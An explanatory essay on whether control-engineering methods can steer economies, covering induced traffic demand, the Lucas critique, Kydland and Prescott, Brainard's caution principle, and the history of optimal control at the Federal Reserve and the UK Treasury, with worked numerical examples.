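# Engineering models in economic and social systems: control, incentives and the case for trusting AI managers

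## What engineers and economists disagree about

Control engineering makes systems such as aircraft and chemical plants behave as their designers want. Engineers describe the system in equations, define a good result, compute the actions that lead to it, and adjust those actions using measurements. Since the 1950s, engineers and economists have argued over whether the same method can steer an economy or any other system made up of people. Many economists doubt it because people notice the rule that governs them and change what they do. The argument now also applies to AI systems, since software that sets prices or pays out benefits is a controller that acts on people.

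A road is enough to show the difference. Suppose a town's main road carries 4,000 vehicles in the peak hour, which is its full capacity, and the trip into the centre takes 30 minutes. (These are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic.) The town's engineer measures the traffic for some months and finds that travel time follows a simple formula:

T = 10 + 20 × V/C

Here T is the length of the trip in minutes, V the number of vehicles in the peak hour and C the road's capacity. Widening the road to carry 5,000 vehicles lowers V/C to 0.8 and shortens the trip to 26 minutes. Saving 4,000 drivers four minutes each every working day justifies substantial spending on the road.

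An economist looks at the same plan and asks who will drive once the road is clear. Some people take the train at present, or leave home at six, or don't make the trip at all, because half an hour in traffic is too much for them. Say that 250 of them join the peak hour for every minute that the trip gets shorter:

V = 4,000 + 250 × (30 − T)

Both equations hold when 4,500 vehicles take 28 minutes, which leaves only half of the promised time saving. The road may still be worth building, since the 500 new drivers must gain something by switching. But the Victoria Transport Policy Institute points out that the extra traffic reduces the congestion relief and adds other costs, including those of crashes and parking. As early as 1962, the economist Anthony Downs proposed a law, quoted by Planetizen, that rush-hour traffic on urban expressways rises to fill the available capacity. Næss, Nicolaisen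 and Strand (2012) complained in *Traffic Forecasts Ignoring Induced Demand* that transport models still often left out the new drivers.

The *planner* is whoever sets the rule or runs the system, which here is the town and elsewhere may be a government, a central bank, a firm or an AI system. The *participants* are the people, firms or software agents whose behaviour the planner tries to steer.

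- A *model* is a set of equations, or a program, that predicts how a system will behave. The engineer's formula for travel time is one.
- An *objective function* is a formula that scores outcomes, which the planner tries to make as high as possible (or as low as possible, if it counts losses). The town might use the total minutes that drivers spend on the road each morning, plus the cost of the works.
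- A *feedback rule* sets the next action from the latest measured state of the system: add a lane whenever the peak trip passes 28 minutes.
- A *policy-invariant parameter*, which economists also call structural, is a number in the model that stays the same when the planner's rule changes. The 10 minutes that the trip takes on an empty road is a good candidate.
- A *strategic response* is a change in participants' behaviour that they make because of the rule and in their own interest, like that of the commuter who gives up the train once the road gets faster.

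The economist's model, like the engineer's, assumes that a number stays fixed. The engineer treated the 4,000 vehicles as fixed, while the economist let the number of vehicles vary and treated the 250 as fixed. If the 250 really is fixed, they have little left to disagree about, because the engineer can add the second equation and optimise as before.

But suppose the town announces the feedback rule in the list above, promising to add a lane whenever the trip takes more than 28 minutes. A developer who believes the promise can build houses at the far end of the road, confident that the town will clear any congestion they cause. The town estimated the 250 before it made the promise, so the number may no longer hold. This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relations estimated under one policy need not hold under another.

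### Three reasons why a model fails

In the simpler case, without the announcement, the trip takes 28 minutes after the wider road opens, two minutes longer than the engineer's forecast of 26.

The engineer may have had the facts wrong. If the roadside counters still record 4,000 vehicles, the drivers did what the engineer expected and the formula for travel time was wrong, perhaps because a junction downstream holds up traffic. Physical models often fail this way. Mariotti (2022), in *Institutionalizing a Pluralistic Alliance between Economics and Engineering*, cites the economist Hal Varian's examples of what a model can leave out, which are wind and snow in civil engineering, and psychological biases and social norms in markets. If the modeller overlooked a steady habit, that is also a factual error, and closer study of the participants would correct it.

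The engineer's formula may instead be accurate, and the forecast may have failed because drivers responded to the rule. In that case, the counters record 4,500 vehicles because the faster road attracted the extra 500.

The remaining possibility is that an accurate model was used to pursue the wrong objective. The trip takes 26 minutes, exactly as forecast, but the residents are furious because they wanted a quieter street or a better bus. Measuring travel time would not reveal this problem.

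Engineered systems also suffer from bad data and incomplete objectives, and only strategic response is specific to systems that run on incentives. A bridge can collapse because someone had the wrong data on its load, and a boiler controller can hold a perfect temperature while burning twice as much fuel as intended. Machines also react to what their controllers do, sometimes violently, but a beam does not bend in anticipation of a load, whereas people can change their behavior as soon as a policy is announced.

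Telling the cases apart takes work in practice. Those 500 extra vehicles might have come anyway, because the town was growing. An article in Access Magazine, drawing on experience in Chicago, points out that planners build roads where they forecast traffic growth, so a correlation between new roads and new traffic could simply mean that the planning process works. Calling the 500 a strategic response requires at least a rough estimate of how many vehicles would have come if the town had built nothing. The causes also mix. When a health service pays clinics by the number of patients seen, its objective is slightly wrong, but the error may do little harm until the clinics start to shorten their appointments.

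Evidence about automated managers needs the same sorting before it can support either side. A benefits system that pays the wrong sums because its income records are faulty is a bad system, but it doesn't prove the economists' objection, since better records would fix it. Similarly, an AI system's success in running a power station is little evidence that it could set the price of electricity, because customers will react to the price.

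### When the system can read the rule

The economists Kydland and Prescott isolated the strategic response in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) by assuming away the other two problems. Their planner has an objective function that everyone agrees on, and knows the size and timing of every action's effects. Even so, a planner who picks the best action at each moment generally misses the best outcome. They wrote that economic planning is "not a game against nature", because the other players are rational and think about what the planner will do next.

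Kydland and Prescott criticized *optimal control*, which means computing the sequence of actions that gives the best score in a system whose laws of motion the planner takes as known. They accepted that it is the right tool wherever present outcomes depend only on the current state and on policy decisions up to now. They argued that it fails when people also act on the policies they expect later. In their account, people don't have to forecast well for this to happen, as long as they have some idea of how policy follows conditions, for example that taxes tend to fall in recessions.

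"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) concludes that control theory cannot be applied to economic planning when participants have *rational expectations*, meaning that their forecasts are right on average given what they know, including the planner's rule. One can accept the argument without going that far. In the paper's two-period example, the problem disappears if tomorrow's policy has no effect on today's choices, so presumably it is small where that effect is small. The argument shows that something is lost but not how much, and the loss will differ between a bond market and a bus timetable.

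Control theorists had in mind problems such as landing a spacecraft on a small spot on the moon. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* reproduces a description of this problem by Rudolf Kalman, one of the founders of modern control theory. The equations of celestial mechanics are highly accurate, and the engineers know the craft's physical characteristics because they are building it. They still have to find a control law that sets the rockets according to the measured deviation from the planned path. Kalman added that only the mathematical structure of the equations matters, not the physical object they represent. An economist would object that if the object is a population that can read the control law, the equations may change when the law does.

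Some economists object to the planner's position as well as to the planner's equations. In a 2016 passage reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek, Arnold Kling complains that the engineering approach presumes an adviser who stands outside the economy and sees clearly what would improve it. He also thinks it wrongly assumes that participants can't adapt to solve problems for themselves. This second complaint is a useful reminder that people's responses don't always undermine a plan. When a bridge closes, for example, drivers help the planner by finding their own way round it.

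### An argument between users of the same mathematics

Engineering and economics share history and methods. Engineers, including Jules Dupuit and Vilfredo Pareto, played a large part in founding modern microeconomics. Economists use optimisation throughout their work, to describe how a household saves, how a firm invests and how a government ought to tax. The economists who did most to discredit the control of economies came out of a business school that engineering had shaped. This makes the popular view that Friedrich Hayek complained about in 1935 badly wrong. He said most people saw the economist as "the odious individual who sits back in his armchair" and explains why the engineer's efforts fail.

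The Graduate School of Industrial Administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh began doing research on planning for the US Air Force in 1949, and later did so for the Navy. According to Klein, the clients wanted rules that people could use, which meant that a middle manager had to be able to work out the production rule in a few hours with a desk calculator, and someone with no mathematics had to be able to update it in five minutes once a month.

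These demands shaped the theory. Herbert Simon, one of the school's founders, showed that if losses are quadratic (if they grow with the square of the error), the planner can replace an uncertain quantity by its average. In the simplest case a factory chooses output x before it knows demand D, and loses (x − D)². Then

expected loss = (x − average D)² + variance of D

The variance doesn't depend on x, so the best choice is to produce the average demand and ignore the rest of the distribution. The Carnegie group also took up dynamic programming, a related tool that the mathematician Richard Bellman devised for military problems. Bellman's first assignment, according to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, was to work out how best to use America's nine nuclear bombs. Dynamic programming breaks a long problem into stages and looks for a rule that gives the best action in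 each state.

Simon's student John Muth worked on the same factory-planning project but drew the opposite lesson. Simon thought that people with little information and little time to calculate settle for what is good enough. Muth thought economic models assumed too little rationality, and in 1961 he proposed that firms' expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory. Lucas taught at Carnegie from 1963 to 1974, Prescott was a professor there for most of the 1970s, and Kydland took his doctorate there. Lucas later recalled learning at Carnegie to ask how resources *should* be allocated, which nobody had taught him as a student at Chicago because it was so hostile to planning.

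Muth's proposal turned planners' tools into an argument against planners. It assumes that the people in a model use the same model as the modeller, which the economist Thomas Sargent called a "communism of models". Unlike a spacecraft, Muth's firms have a theory of their controller, so they take the planner's rule into account.

Historians disagree about how much control theory survived the rational expectations revolution. Boumans (2019), in *The engineering tools that shaped the rational expectations revolution*, argues that Lucas replaced one kind of engineering, based on feedback loops, with another, the mathematics of communication, which treats people as receivers who filter a signal from noise. He disagrees with Esther-Mirjam Sent, who holds that control techniques remained essential. On either account, the new economics drew heavily on engineering. Boumans quotes Lucas in 1980 describing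 the economist's task as writing a FORTRAN program that takes policy rules as input and gives statistics on the economy's behaviour as output.

An engineer could accept that description of the job. Engineers and economists disagree about what the program may hold fixed from one run to the next. A planner who relies on past behaviour holds the participants' habits fixed and varies the policy. Lucas and Prescott hold fixed what the participants want and are able to do, and recompute their habits under each policy. That is safer if wants and abilities stay the same when the policy changes, and if people work out their best response roughly as the program does. Both conditions are claims about people that mathematics can't settle.

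Mariotti sorts the dealings between the two fields into three kinds. Economics *for* engineering is the costing and investment appraisal that engineering students learn. Economics *as* engineering is the work of economists who design markets and other institutions to meet a goal. Economics *and* engineering is a partnership of equals, which Mariotti wants to make closer so that each field changes the other. Adelstein (2021), in *Economics not engineering*, replied that economics should seek knowledge for its own sake, while engineering always serves somebody's purpose, and that economists need to keep their distance to judge that purpose. He fears that a merged discipline would pursue the wrong objective, and expects it to become a tool for profit-seeking. Cincotti (2021), in *Facing the complexity of the economy*, welcomed the alliance and was more concerned with how people respond. He agrees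 with Lucas that the multipliers of Keynesian economics, which give the effect of government spending on output, change with the policy that relies on them. But he rejects rational expectations as the remedy, because the theory doesn't explain how badly informed people arrive at the right forecast. He prefers agent-based models, which simulate large numbers of people who each act on limited information. Modellers who use them still have to decide which features of the simulated people will stay the same when the policy changes.

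## The engineering case: an economy can be steered by a model and feedback

Control engineers claim that a planner can keep an economy near a target without understanding it completely. They say a roughly correct model is enough if the planner measures the economy regularly and corrects each deviation.

Let y be the gap between total output and the level the planner wants, in percentage points, and let u be the planner's action, such as extra government spending. Suppose the gap changes from one quarter to the next like this:

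y(t+1) = 0.8 × y(t) + 0.5 × u(t) + shock

The 0.8 means four-fifths of a gap remains one quarter later if the planner does nothing. The 0.5 means each unit of action moves the next quarter's gap by half a point. The shock stands for strikes, bad harvests and everything else nobody foresees. It averages zero, and one quarter's shock does not help predict the next.

If the planner does nothing, part of each shock remains when the next one arrives. The variance of the gap (its average squared size) settles at V, where V = 0.8² × V + the variance of the shock. V is therefore 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.78, times the variance of the shock.

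If the planner follows the feedback rule u = −1.6y, the action adds 0.5 × (−1.6y) = −0.8y to the next quarter's gap. This cancels the 0.8y left over from this quarter. Only the new shock remains, so the gap's variance falls from 2.78 to 1. No rule can do better, because the planner has to act before the shock arrives.

Nobody knows that the number is 0.8, so call the true figure a. Under the rule, the planner carries over a − 0.8 of each gap into the next quarter, and gaps die out as long as that lies between −1 and 1, which means the rule is stable for any a between −0.2 and 1.8. If a is really 1.1, each gap would be a tenth larger than the last without intervention, but the same rule, worked out from the wrong number, still holds the variance to 1.10. Engineers trust feedback when their knowledge is incomplete because the effect of a mistake shows up in the next measurement, and the rule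 then corrects most of it. A spending schedule fixed years ahead from the same faulty model would not make this correction.

A stable rule can still do harm. If a is really 0.2, the economy nearly settles by itself, with a variance of 1.04, and the planner's overcorrection raises the variance to 1.56. The rule reduces the variance only if a is above 0.4.

Late data are more dangerous than this. Suppose the planner sees each gap a quarter late and applies u = −1.6y to the old figure. The economy then swings above and below its target with a variance of 3.46, which is worse than doing nothing. The planner can bring the variance down to 1.64 by using the equation to estimate the current gap from last quarter's gap and the action already taken, then responding to that estimate. Governments always work with late figures, so they need a model as well as feedback.

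### Acting with less force when the effect is uncertain

The planner may be equally unsure of the 0.5. Herbert Simon's factory result showed that a planner with quadratic losses can ignore uncertainty that only adds to the outcome. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) found that the planner must account for uncertainty about the effect of the action itself, because a stronger action magnifies it.

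Suppose the effect varies from quarter to quarter around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected squared gap next quarter is

(0.8y + 0.5u)² + 0.25² × u² + variance of the shock

The middle term grows as the planner acts more forcefully. Minimising the whole expression over u gives 0.4y + 0.3125u = 0, or u = −1.28y. The planner now aims to remove only four-fifths of the gap it expects, leaving the rest to reduce the risk of overshooting.

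In this example caution lowers the variance only slightly, from 1.19 with the original rule to 1.15 with the cautious one. It helps much more when the planner knows little about the instrument's strength. If the standard deviation is 0.5, as large as the effect itself, the original rule gives a variance of 2.78, which is no better than doing nothing. The best rule is then u = −0.8y, which responds half as strongly as the original rule and still removes almost half of the variance, bringing it down to 1.47.

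The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* calls Brainard's analysis of this problem the first and most influential, and central bankers still cite the principle when they move interest rates in small steps. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it to successive decisions and shows that gradual adjustment is then the best policy. However, *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, points out that uncertainty about other numbers in a model can justify stronger action. In the scalar example, this happens if gaps tend to persist most in the quarters when policy works best. Whether uncertainty calls for caution therefore depends on which part of the model is uncertain.

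### Engineers take up the economy

On 18 July 1951, engineers at a conference on automatic control in Cranfield, England, spent an evening discussing economics. *Control Theory and Economic Policy Optimization* (Derakhshan, 2015) treats the session as the symbolic start of the partnership between the two fields. Arnold Tustin, a professor of electrical engineering, showed that economists' models of national income matched the diagrams engineers drew for machines with feedback. The participants concluded that control engineers could help economists maintain full employment without inflation.

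A. W. Phillips, an engineer who had become an economist, gave the idea a precise form in 1954. In his model, the government adds to or subtracts from private demand according to how far output is from full employment. He compared several ways of setting this response, all from control theory. A *proportional* policy, such as u = −1.6y, responds to the current gap, but it doesn't fully offset a persistent shock. If the shocks in the scalar example average −1 instead of zero, the rule leaves output permanently one point too low on average. An *integral* policy responds to the sum of all past gaps, so the response keeps growing until the gap has closed, but the accumulated response can then carry the economy past its target. Phillips combined the proportional and integral policies.

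His most useful finding was that simple models of the economy can become unstable under stabilisation policies that seem intuitively right, as Neck puts it in *The Contribution of Control Theory to the Analysis of Economic Policy*. The delayed version of the scalar rule is a small example. Control theory made it possible to find such policies on paper before a government tried them.

Phillips worked by trial and error on small models, and that method didn't extend to large ones. Optimal control offered a way to calculate the policy instead, but computers in the 1960s were too slow to do this for econometric models, whose equations economists estimate from past data. The calculation became practical around 1970. Robert Pindyck, who held two degrees in electrical engineering, computed optimal paths for the money supply, government spending and taxes in a small model of the US economy for his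 doctorate at MIT in 1971. At Imperial College London, the control engineer John Westcott and his colleague Kent Wall did similar work with a 26-equation British model. In 1973, Triveni Upadhyay took Pindyck's model and had the controller estimate the unknown numbers while it steered. In his simulations, this gave lower losses than treating the numbers as known.

Neck reports that staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used optimal control from September 1972 to prepare recommendations on the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. Hopes for the method were high, and he quotes *Business Week* in 1973 looking forward to "a mathematical supertool". According to an account quoted in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (Chatelain and Ralf, 2020), the Fed had been compiling a "menu" book of simulations that showed what would follow from various policy choices.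 Some economists wanted to replace the menu with the single policy that optimal control recommended.

### What the control runs found

In *Discretion in the Choice of Macroeconomic Policies*, Garbade (1975) tested feedback most directly. He estimated a model of the US economy with about forty equations, gave a simulated government six policy instruments, and computed the best plan for the eleven quarters from early 1960, assuming every shock took its average value. He then ran the model thirty times with random shocks. The average loss was 10,532 when the government stuck to the plan and 5,298 when it adjusted the plan each quarter in response to what had happened. The adjustments also cut the uncertainty about output and unemployment by about half, although they made house building less stable.

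With only thirty runs and such variable losses, Garbade's figures imply a standard error of about 3,000 on the loss from the fixed plan, so "half" is a rough estimate. He also tested the feedback rule on the same model he had derived it from, and he said that the gains depend on having a valid representation of the economy.

In *Optimal Macroeconomic Control Policies*, Craine, Havenner and Tinsley (1976) at the Fed asked how much better policy could have been between 1971 and the middle of 1974. They used a condensed version of a large US model, with 61 variables, and a loss function that gave squared unemployment twice the weight of squared inflation. With the money supply as the only instrument, the best policy produced a loss of 972, while the loss from actual policy was 1,115, about 15 percent higher. A policy with the same average money stock but a constant rate of money growth produced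 a loss of 1,626, which counted against economists' proposals that the central bank keep money growth fixed.

The 15 percent figure calls for caution because the optimiser had advance information about the rise in oil prices, which no policymaker had in 1971. It also achieved its score by allowing more inflation (5.2 percent on average, against 4.3) in return for less unemployment (4.4 percent against 5.5). Craine and colleagues acknowledged that the policymakers of the time probably had different priorities.

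In their last experiment, Craine and colleagues removed all limits on how sharply money and government spending could move. The loss dropped to 749, and average unemployment and average inflation both came out at around 3.5 percent, much better than in reality. The optimiser exploited a peculiarity in the model's wage equation, in which a *rise* in unemployment held wages down. It drove unemployment almost to zero for a quarter, with a burst of inflation, then let unemployment jump, and repeated the cycle whenever this lowered the loss. In two of the quarters government spending was negative. Craine and colleagues said that nobody could seriously consider the policy. The result is a serious qualification to the case for control. The feedback in the scalar example tolerates errors in the model, but an unrestricted optimiser can exploit them because it searches for whatever scores best in the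 model.

### Britain asks for a verdict

Britain looked like the best place to try optimal control seriously. Bray (1974), in *Predictive Control of a Stochastic Model of the U.K. Economy*, argued that America had too many authorities for anyone to be in charge, whereas a British government controlled both Parliament and the Bank of England. He also thought that the Treasury was already practising control, but badly. Governments rarely departed by more than 0.5 percent of national output from the path their forecasts recommended for the coming year, yet the forecasts from his own small model had a standard error of 1.75 percent, so governments were basing policy on random forecast error.

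Jeremy Bray simulated the Treasury's routine from 1974 to 1978, with forecasts, budgets and random shocks. In one run, his simulated government raised the value of the pound by 10 percent in 1976 because trade looked strong, then lowered it by 10 percent early the next year because forecasts showed trade weakening. Overall, the corrections brought no clear improvement over leaving policy alone. Bray hoped proper optimal control would do better, but said the improvement might be slight.

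He also suggested a practical way to construct the objective function. Since politicians can't be expected to rank every possible future of the economy, they would answer narrower questions, such as "If consumer spending grew by 7 percent last year and prices by 6 percent, how much do you care, from 0 to 10, about one more percentage point of each?" Their answers for different figures trace out a quadratic objective function.

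In June 1976 Bray, by then in Parliament, asked the government about its new Committee on Policy Optimisation. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, the committee was to review the state of optimal control as applied to economic policy and recommend whether the Treasury could usefully adopt it. R. J. Ball of the London Business School chaired the committee, whose members included the economist James Mirrlees, the econometrician Denis Sargan, and officials from the Treasury and the Bank of England.

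The Ball Committee concluded in March 1978 that applying optimal control to economic policy was "feasible" and "likely to be of value" as a working tool for running simulations and testing models, but it could not call this "the single most important priority" for the Treasury's modellers (quoted in Derakhshan). In the Commons that May, the Conservative MP Terence Higgins asked why ministers should not state their objectives explicitly, so that the committee's method would have something to maximise. The minister said he would bear the suggestion in mind (Hansard, 1978).

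The Treasury responded in July with three economists for research, more academic consultants and a stronger advisory panel, but nobody put a controller in charge of the economy. According to Hansard, the Treasury would continue to study optimisation.

Working at the Bank of England, Hall, Harnett and Stephenson (1988) summarised, in *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models*, three objections that the Ball Report had made ten years earlier. Economists were unsure which model was correct, they had trouble finding a suitable objective function, and rational people change their behaviour when policy changes. The forecast for the widened road could fail in the same three ways. Hall and colleagues thought that uncertainty about the model was now the main obstacle, and they offered a partial remedy. Using the Bank's model of about 600 variables, they computed the government spending that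 would keep Britain's current account balance at zero for three years. In a run without shocks, the typical miss was 20. When they added random shocks and averaged 500 runs, it was 71, because positive and negative shocks don't cancel out in a non-linear model. Allowing for this in the calculation reduced the miss to 11. The method can therefore cope with random shocks in a complicated model, but it can't show that the model is correct.

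By the time of the Ball Report, economists had largely lost faith in active stabilisation. In *What Can Stabilization Policy Achieve?* (1978), Gordon wrote that within a decade the profession had moved from widespread belief in it to "a pandemic suspicion" that it might do no good at all.

### What central banks kept

Feedback returned in 1993, in a form simple enough to fit on one line. The economist John Taylor proposed that a central bank set its interest rate, in percent, as follows:

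interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

With inflation at 4 percent and output 1 percent above its sustainable level, the Taylor rule sets the interest rate at 7.5 percent. If inflation then rises by one point, the rate rises by one and a half. Borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, so spending slows and inflation comes down. If the rate rose by only half a point, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms, and the central bank would add to the inflation it meant to reduce. Chatelain and Ralf regard the Taylor rule as the resurrection of Phillips's approach, and it is a proportional feedback rule with two measurements instead of one.

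The Fed's staff use variants of Taylor's rule in their simulations. One, in a Federal Reserve memo of May 2020, sets the new rate as a weighted average, with 85 percent of the weight on last quarter's rate and 15 percent on a formula like Taylor's. If the current rate is 3 percent and the formula gives 4.7 percent, the central bank raises the rate to about 3.25 percent. Brainard's reasoning recommends this kind of gradual adjustment.

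A second example shows the advantage of a rule over a forecast. In December 2020 the Federal Reserve's staff expected the interest rate to stay near zero until the spring of 2025. Their forecast used a rule, given in the *Report to the FOMC on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy* (2020), that keeps the rate at its floor until the quarter after unemployment has fallen below 4.1 percent and inflation has risen above 2 percent. Inflation then surged, and both conditions held by the first quarter of 2022. Under the rule, the rate would have risen three years earlier than the staff had forecast. That may still have been too late, but following the forecast would have been far worse.

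Full optimal control has survived as well. Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, describe how the Fed's staff compute it with FRB/US, their large model of the American economy. The loss for each quarter is

(inflation − 2)² + (unemployment − its normal rate)² + (change in the interest rate)²

The computer searches for the path of interest rates with the lowest total loss over twenty years, weighting each quarter's loss 1 percent less than the previous quarter's. In September 2012 unemployment was about 8 percent, against a normal rate of 5.6, and inflation was about 1.5 percent, against a target of 2. The unemployment term was 2.4² = 5.76 and the inflation term 0.5² = 0.25. Because the unemployment term was so much larger, the optimal policy was to keep the interest rate near zero until early 2016, three quarters longer than in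 the baseline forecast. In the model, this policy brought unemployment down faster and later raised inflation a little above 2 percent.

Two years later, with a revised model and a better outlook, the same exercise no longer made inflation overshoot, and the rate first rose slightly earlier than in the new baseline. Giving unemployment ten times the weight in the 2012 exercise delayed the first rise by another three quarters. Brayton and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat the optimal paths with caution, and suggest that simple rules may hold up better when the model is wrong. Hall and colleagues had argued that there was no strong theoretical reason to expect this. The scalar example can't settle the disagreement because its best rule is also simple.

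These methods are still used to advise policymakers. In *Research and Structural Macroeconomic Modeling at the Federal Reserve* (January 2026), the Fed economist Martin Bodenstein lists FRB/US among the central bank's main models. He illustrates its use with simple rules and optimal-control exercises from a June 2018 staff report, and cites a 2025 paper that adjusts optimal policy for risk. The Fed updated the data in the model's public version, *FRB/US in EViews*, on 5 May 2026. But a committee still sets the interest rate. More than fifty years of control runs have produced much evidence about what controllers achieve inside models, but very little about what one would achieve in charge of an economy.

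### The assumption behind the case

The engineering case assumes that the planner's model still describes how people behave once the planner adopts the rule. In the scalar example, the 0.8 and the 0.5 must not change with the policy, or must at least stay within the margin that feedback allows. That margin is wide, and it is the same whatever causes a number to change. If people's response to the rule raises 0.8 to 1.2, u = −1.6y still holds the variance to 1.19. This is the engineer's best answer to Robert Lucas's objection that habits change with policy. Chatelain and Ralf argue that economists overstated both that objection and Kydland and Prescott's.

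The margin covers errors in the equation's numbers, but not a missing term. If people act today on what they expect the planner to do next year, today's gap depends on future values of u, which the scalar equation leaves out. Neck adds that control theory allows for only one decision-maker with the final say. Trade unions and employers have their own objectives, and he thinks game theory is the better tool for dealing with them.

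In FRB/US, spending depends on the interest rates people expect up to thirty years ahead. To compute the optimal path, Brayton and colleagues had to assume that investors, and everyone who sets wages and prices, fully understand the Fed's plan and believe the Fed will keep to it over the next several years. Households, and firms deciding what to invest, form their expectations in the model from average relationships in past data, so the calculation also assumes that they will forecast as they did under earlier policies.

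## The Lucas critique: people change their behaviour when policy changes

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that economists shouldn't assume people will keep forecasting as they did under earlier policies, and that without this assumption their models can't show which of two policies is better.

Lucas started from the method that most of his colleagues took for granted. They described the economy by an equation of the form

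y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, shock)

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices, and x is the set of outside forces that act on it, including policy. θ (theta) is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of each extra dollar that households spend. To compare two policies, an economist puts a sequence of x for each into the equation and sees which produces the better y.

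The comparison works only if θ stays the same whichever sequence the government picks. Lucas gave a reason to doubt that it does. The numbers in θ summarise decisions, such as how much households spend and how many machines firms buy, and people who make these decisions sensibly consider how x will behave in future. When the government changes how it sets x, people who notice will revise their expectations and then their decisions, so θ will change too. An economist who holds θ fixed is therefore calculating the policy's effects as if nobody had noticed the change.

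*Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* (Marcellino and Salmon, 2002) reduces the argument to three short equations. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose x is a policy measure and people set y at twice the x they expect next period. If 0.9 of x carries over from one period to the next, the best forecast of next period's x is 0.9 times its current value, and an economist who plots y against x finds y = 1.8x. If the government then starts to withdraw its measures sooner, so that only 0.3 carries over, people still double what they expect, but the relationship becomes y = 0.6x. The 2 is policy-invariant, but the economist's data showed only the 1.8, which depended on how much of the policy carried over.

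Lucas claimed little originality for the essay, and suggested defining a critique as a paper that "does not fully engage the vanity of its author". He wrote that nearly everything in it was at least implicit in work by Milton Friedman, John Muth and, earlier, Frank Knight, and that founders of econometrics such as Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms.

### Good forecasts don't validate a policy model

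The model-builders could answer that their models forecast well. Lucas agreed and expected them to get better, but he thought this did not answer his critique because of how the forecasters got their results.

If θ were fixed, more data would always improve the estimates, and data from extreme periods would help most. Yet forecasters rarely used their figures for 1929 to 1946. They also refitted their equations often, and when an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted it by the average miss. Lucas thought this was sensible, but it is what people do when they believe that θ changes.

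He compared the practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which θ takes a small random step every period. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.02 a quarter, a forecaster who tracks θ closely will be wrong by about that much next quarter. Over 25 years, the standard deviation of the error grows to 0.2, and it keeps growing without limit. A forecaster can therefore make small errors in the short run and know nothing about the long run. Similarly, the engineer of the widened road can predict next Tuesday's traffic very well from last Tuesday's and still have no idea what a promise to keep adding lanes would do.

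In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), Lucas and Sargent added a second reason to distrust a good fit. Small models built on their own theory fitted past data about as well as the Keynesian models did, even though predictable changes in the money supply affect output only in the Keynesian models. The two kinds of model therefore lead to conflicting policy advice, and a good fit can't be a reason to trust both.

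Lucas argued that a government can't rely on the models even for the next few quarters, because some policies change θ at once. His formula for household spending gives an example. Suppose that in the past households couldn't tell whether a rise in income would last, and spent 43 of every extra 100 in the year they received it. (This follows if they discount the future by 5 percent a year and put a weight of 0.4 on the current year when they forecast their income.) An equation fitted to that behaviour predicts that they will spend 43 of any extra 100 in the first year, whatever the policy. But if the government pays each household a bonus of 100 and makes clear that it will not do so again, a household that spreads the money over its lifetime spends only about 5 in the first year. If the government instead promises 100 every year for good, and people believe it, they spend the full 100 in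 the first year.

### The investment tax credit

Lucas took his most detailed example from work he admired, in which Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax changes affect firms' purchases of equipment. One of these changes was the American investment tax credit of 1962, which let firms subtract part of the price of new equipment from their tax bill. Hall and Jorgenson's method implicitly treated every tax change as permanent, but governments that use a credit to fight recessions want it to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy while it lasts.

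Suppose a firm buys a machine that costs 100 and gets a credit of 10 percent. The cost of capital (what the firm must earn on its money) is 14 percent a year, and the machine loses 15 percent of its value a year through wear. Lucas used both rates. The yearly cost of using the machine is what the firm pays for it, plus 14 percent of that amount, minus what is left of the machine's value a year later.

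That last item depends on expectations. If there is a credit next year, nobody will then pay more for a used machine than the equivalent amount of new machinery costs after the credit, so machines bought this year will be worth less. Suppose the credit always lasts one year, and that each year without it has a one-in-five chance of being followed by a year with it. The credit is then off for an average of five years at a time.

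| What the firm faces | Pays now | Value left after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never any credit | 100 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| A permanent credit | 90 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| An occasional credit, off this year | 100 | 83.3 | 30.7 |
| An occasional credit, on this year | 90 | 85.0 | 17.6 |

The permanent credit lowers the yearly cost by 2.9. When the occasional credit comes on, the cost drops by 13.1, because the firm buys equipment at a discount and its price goes back up the next year. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in cost, and the tax on profits cancels out of the comparison. So the occasional credit has about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method forecasts (13.1 divided by 2.9). In the extreme case, where the credit is almost sure to switch on or off every year, the ratio is close to 7.

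The third row shows that in years without the credit, equipment costs more to use than it would if there were never a credit, because anyone who buys now may miss a discount next year. Firms therefore wait to buy. Compared with having no credits at all, an occasional credit lowers the cost by 11.4 in the years it is offered, or 3.9 times the standard forecast, and raises it in all other years.

Lucas meant these figures as orders of magnitude. He assumed that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and thought a more realistic delay would probably lower 4.5 somewhat. He also held the price of new machines constant. If every firm in the country orders in the same year, the makers will presumably charge more, which would lower the figure further. But the forecast would have to be wrong for many reasons at once for 4.5 to fall to 1.

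In this example, people's response makes the policy several times stronger than forecast. The critique therefore doesn't imply that people's responses defeat policy, which is a common misreading.

### A stable trade-off with no lasting gain

The better-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman argued against the view, held by many economists in the 1960s, that a government could choose a point on this curve and stay there.

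In Lucas's version, each supplier sees the price of its own product rise and can't tell whether demand for the product has grown or all prices are going up. It guesses that the truth is a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Added up over all suppliers, this gives

output gap = slope × (inflation − expected inflation)

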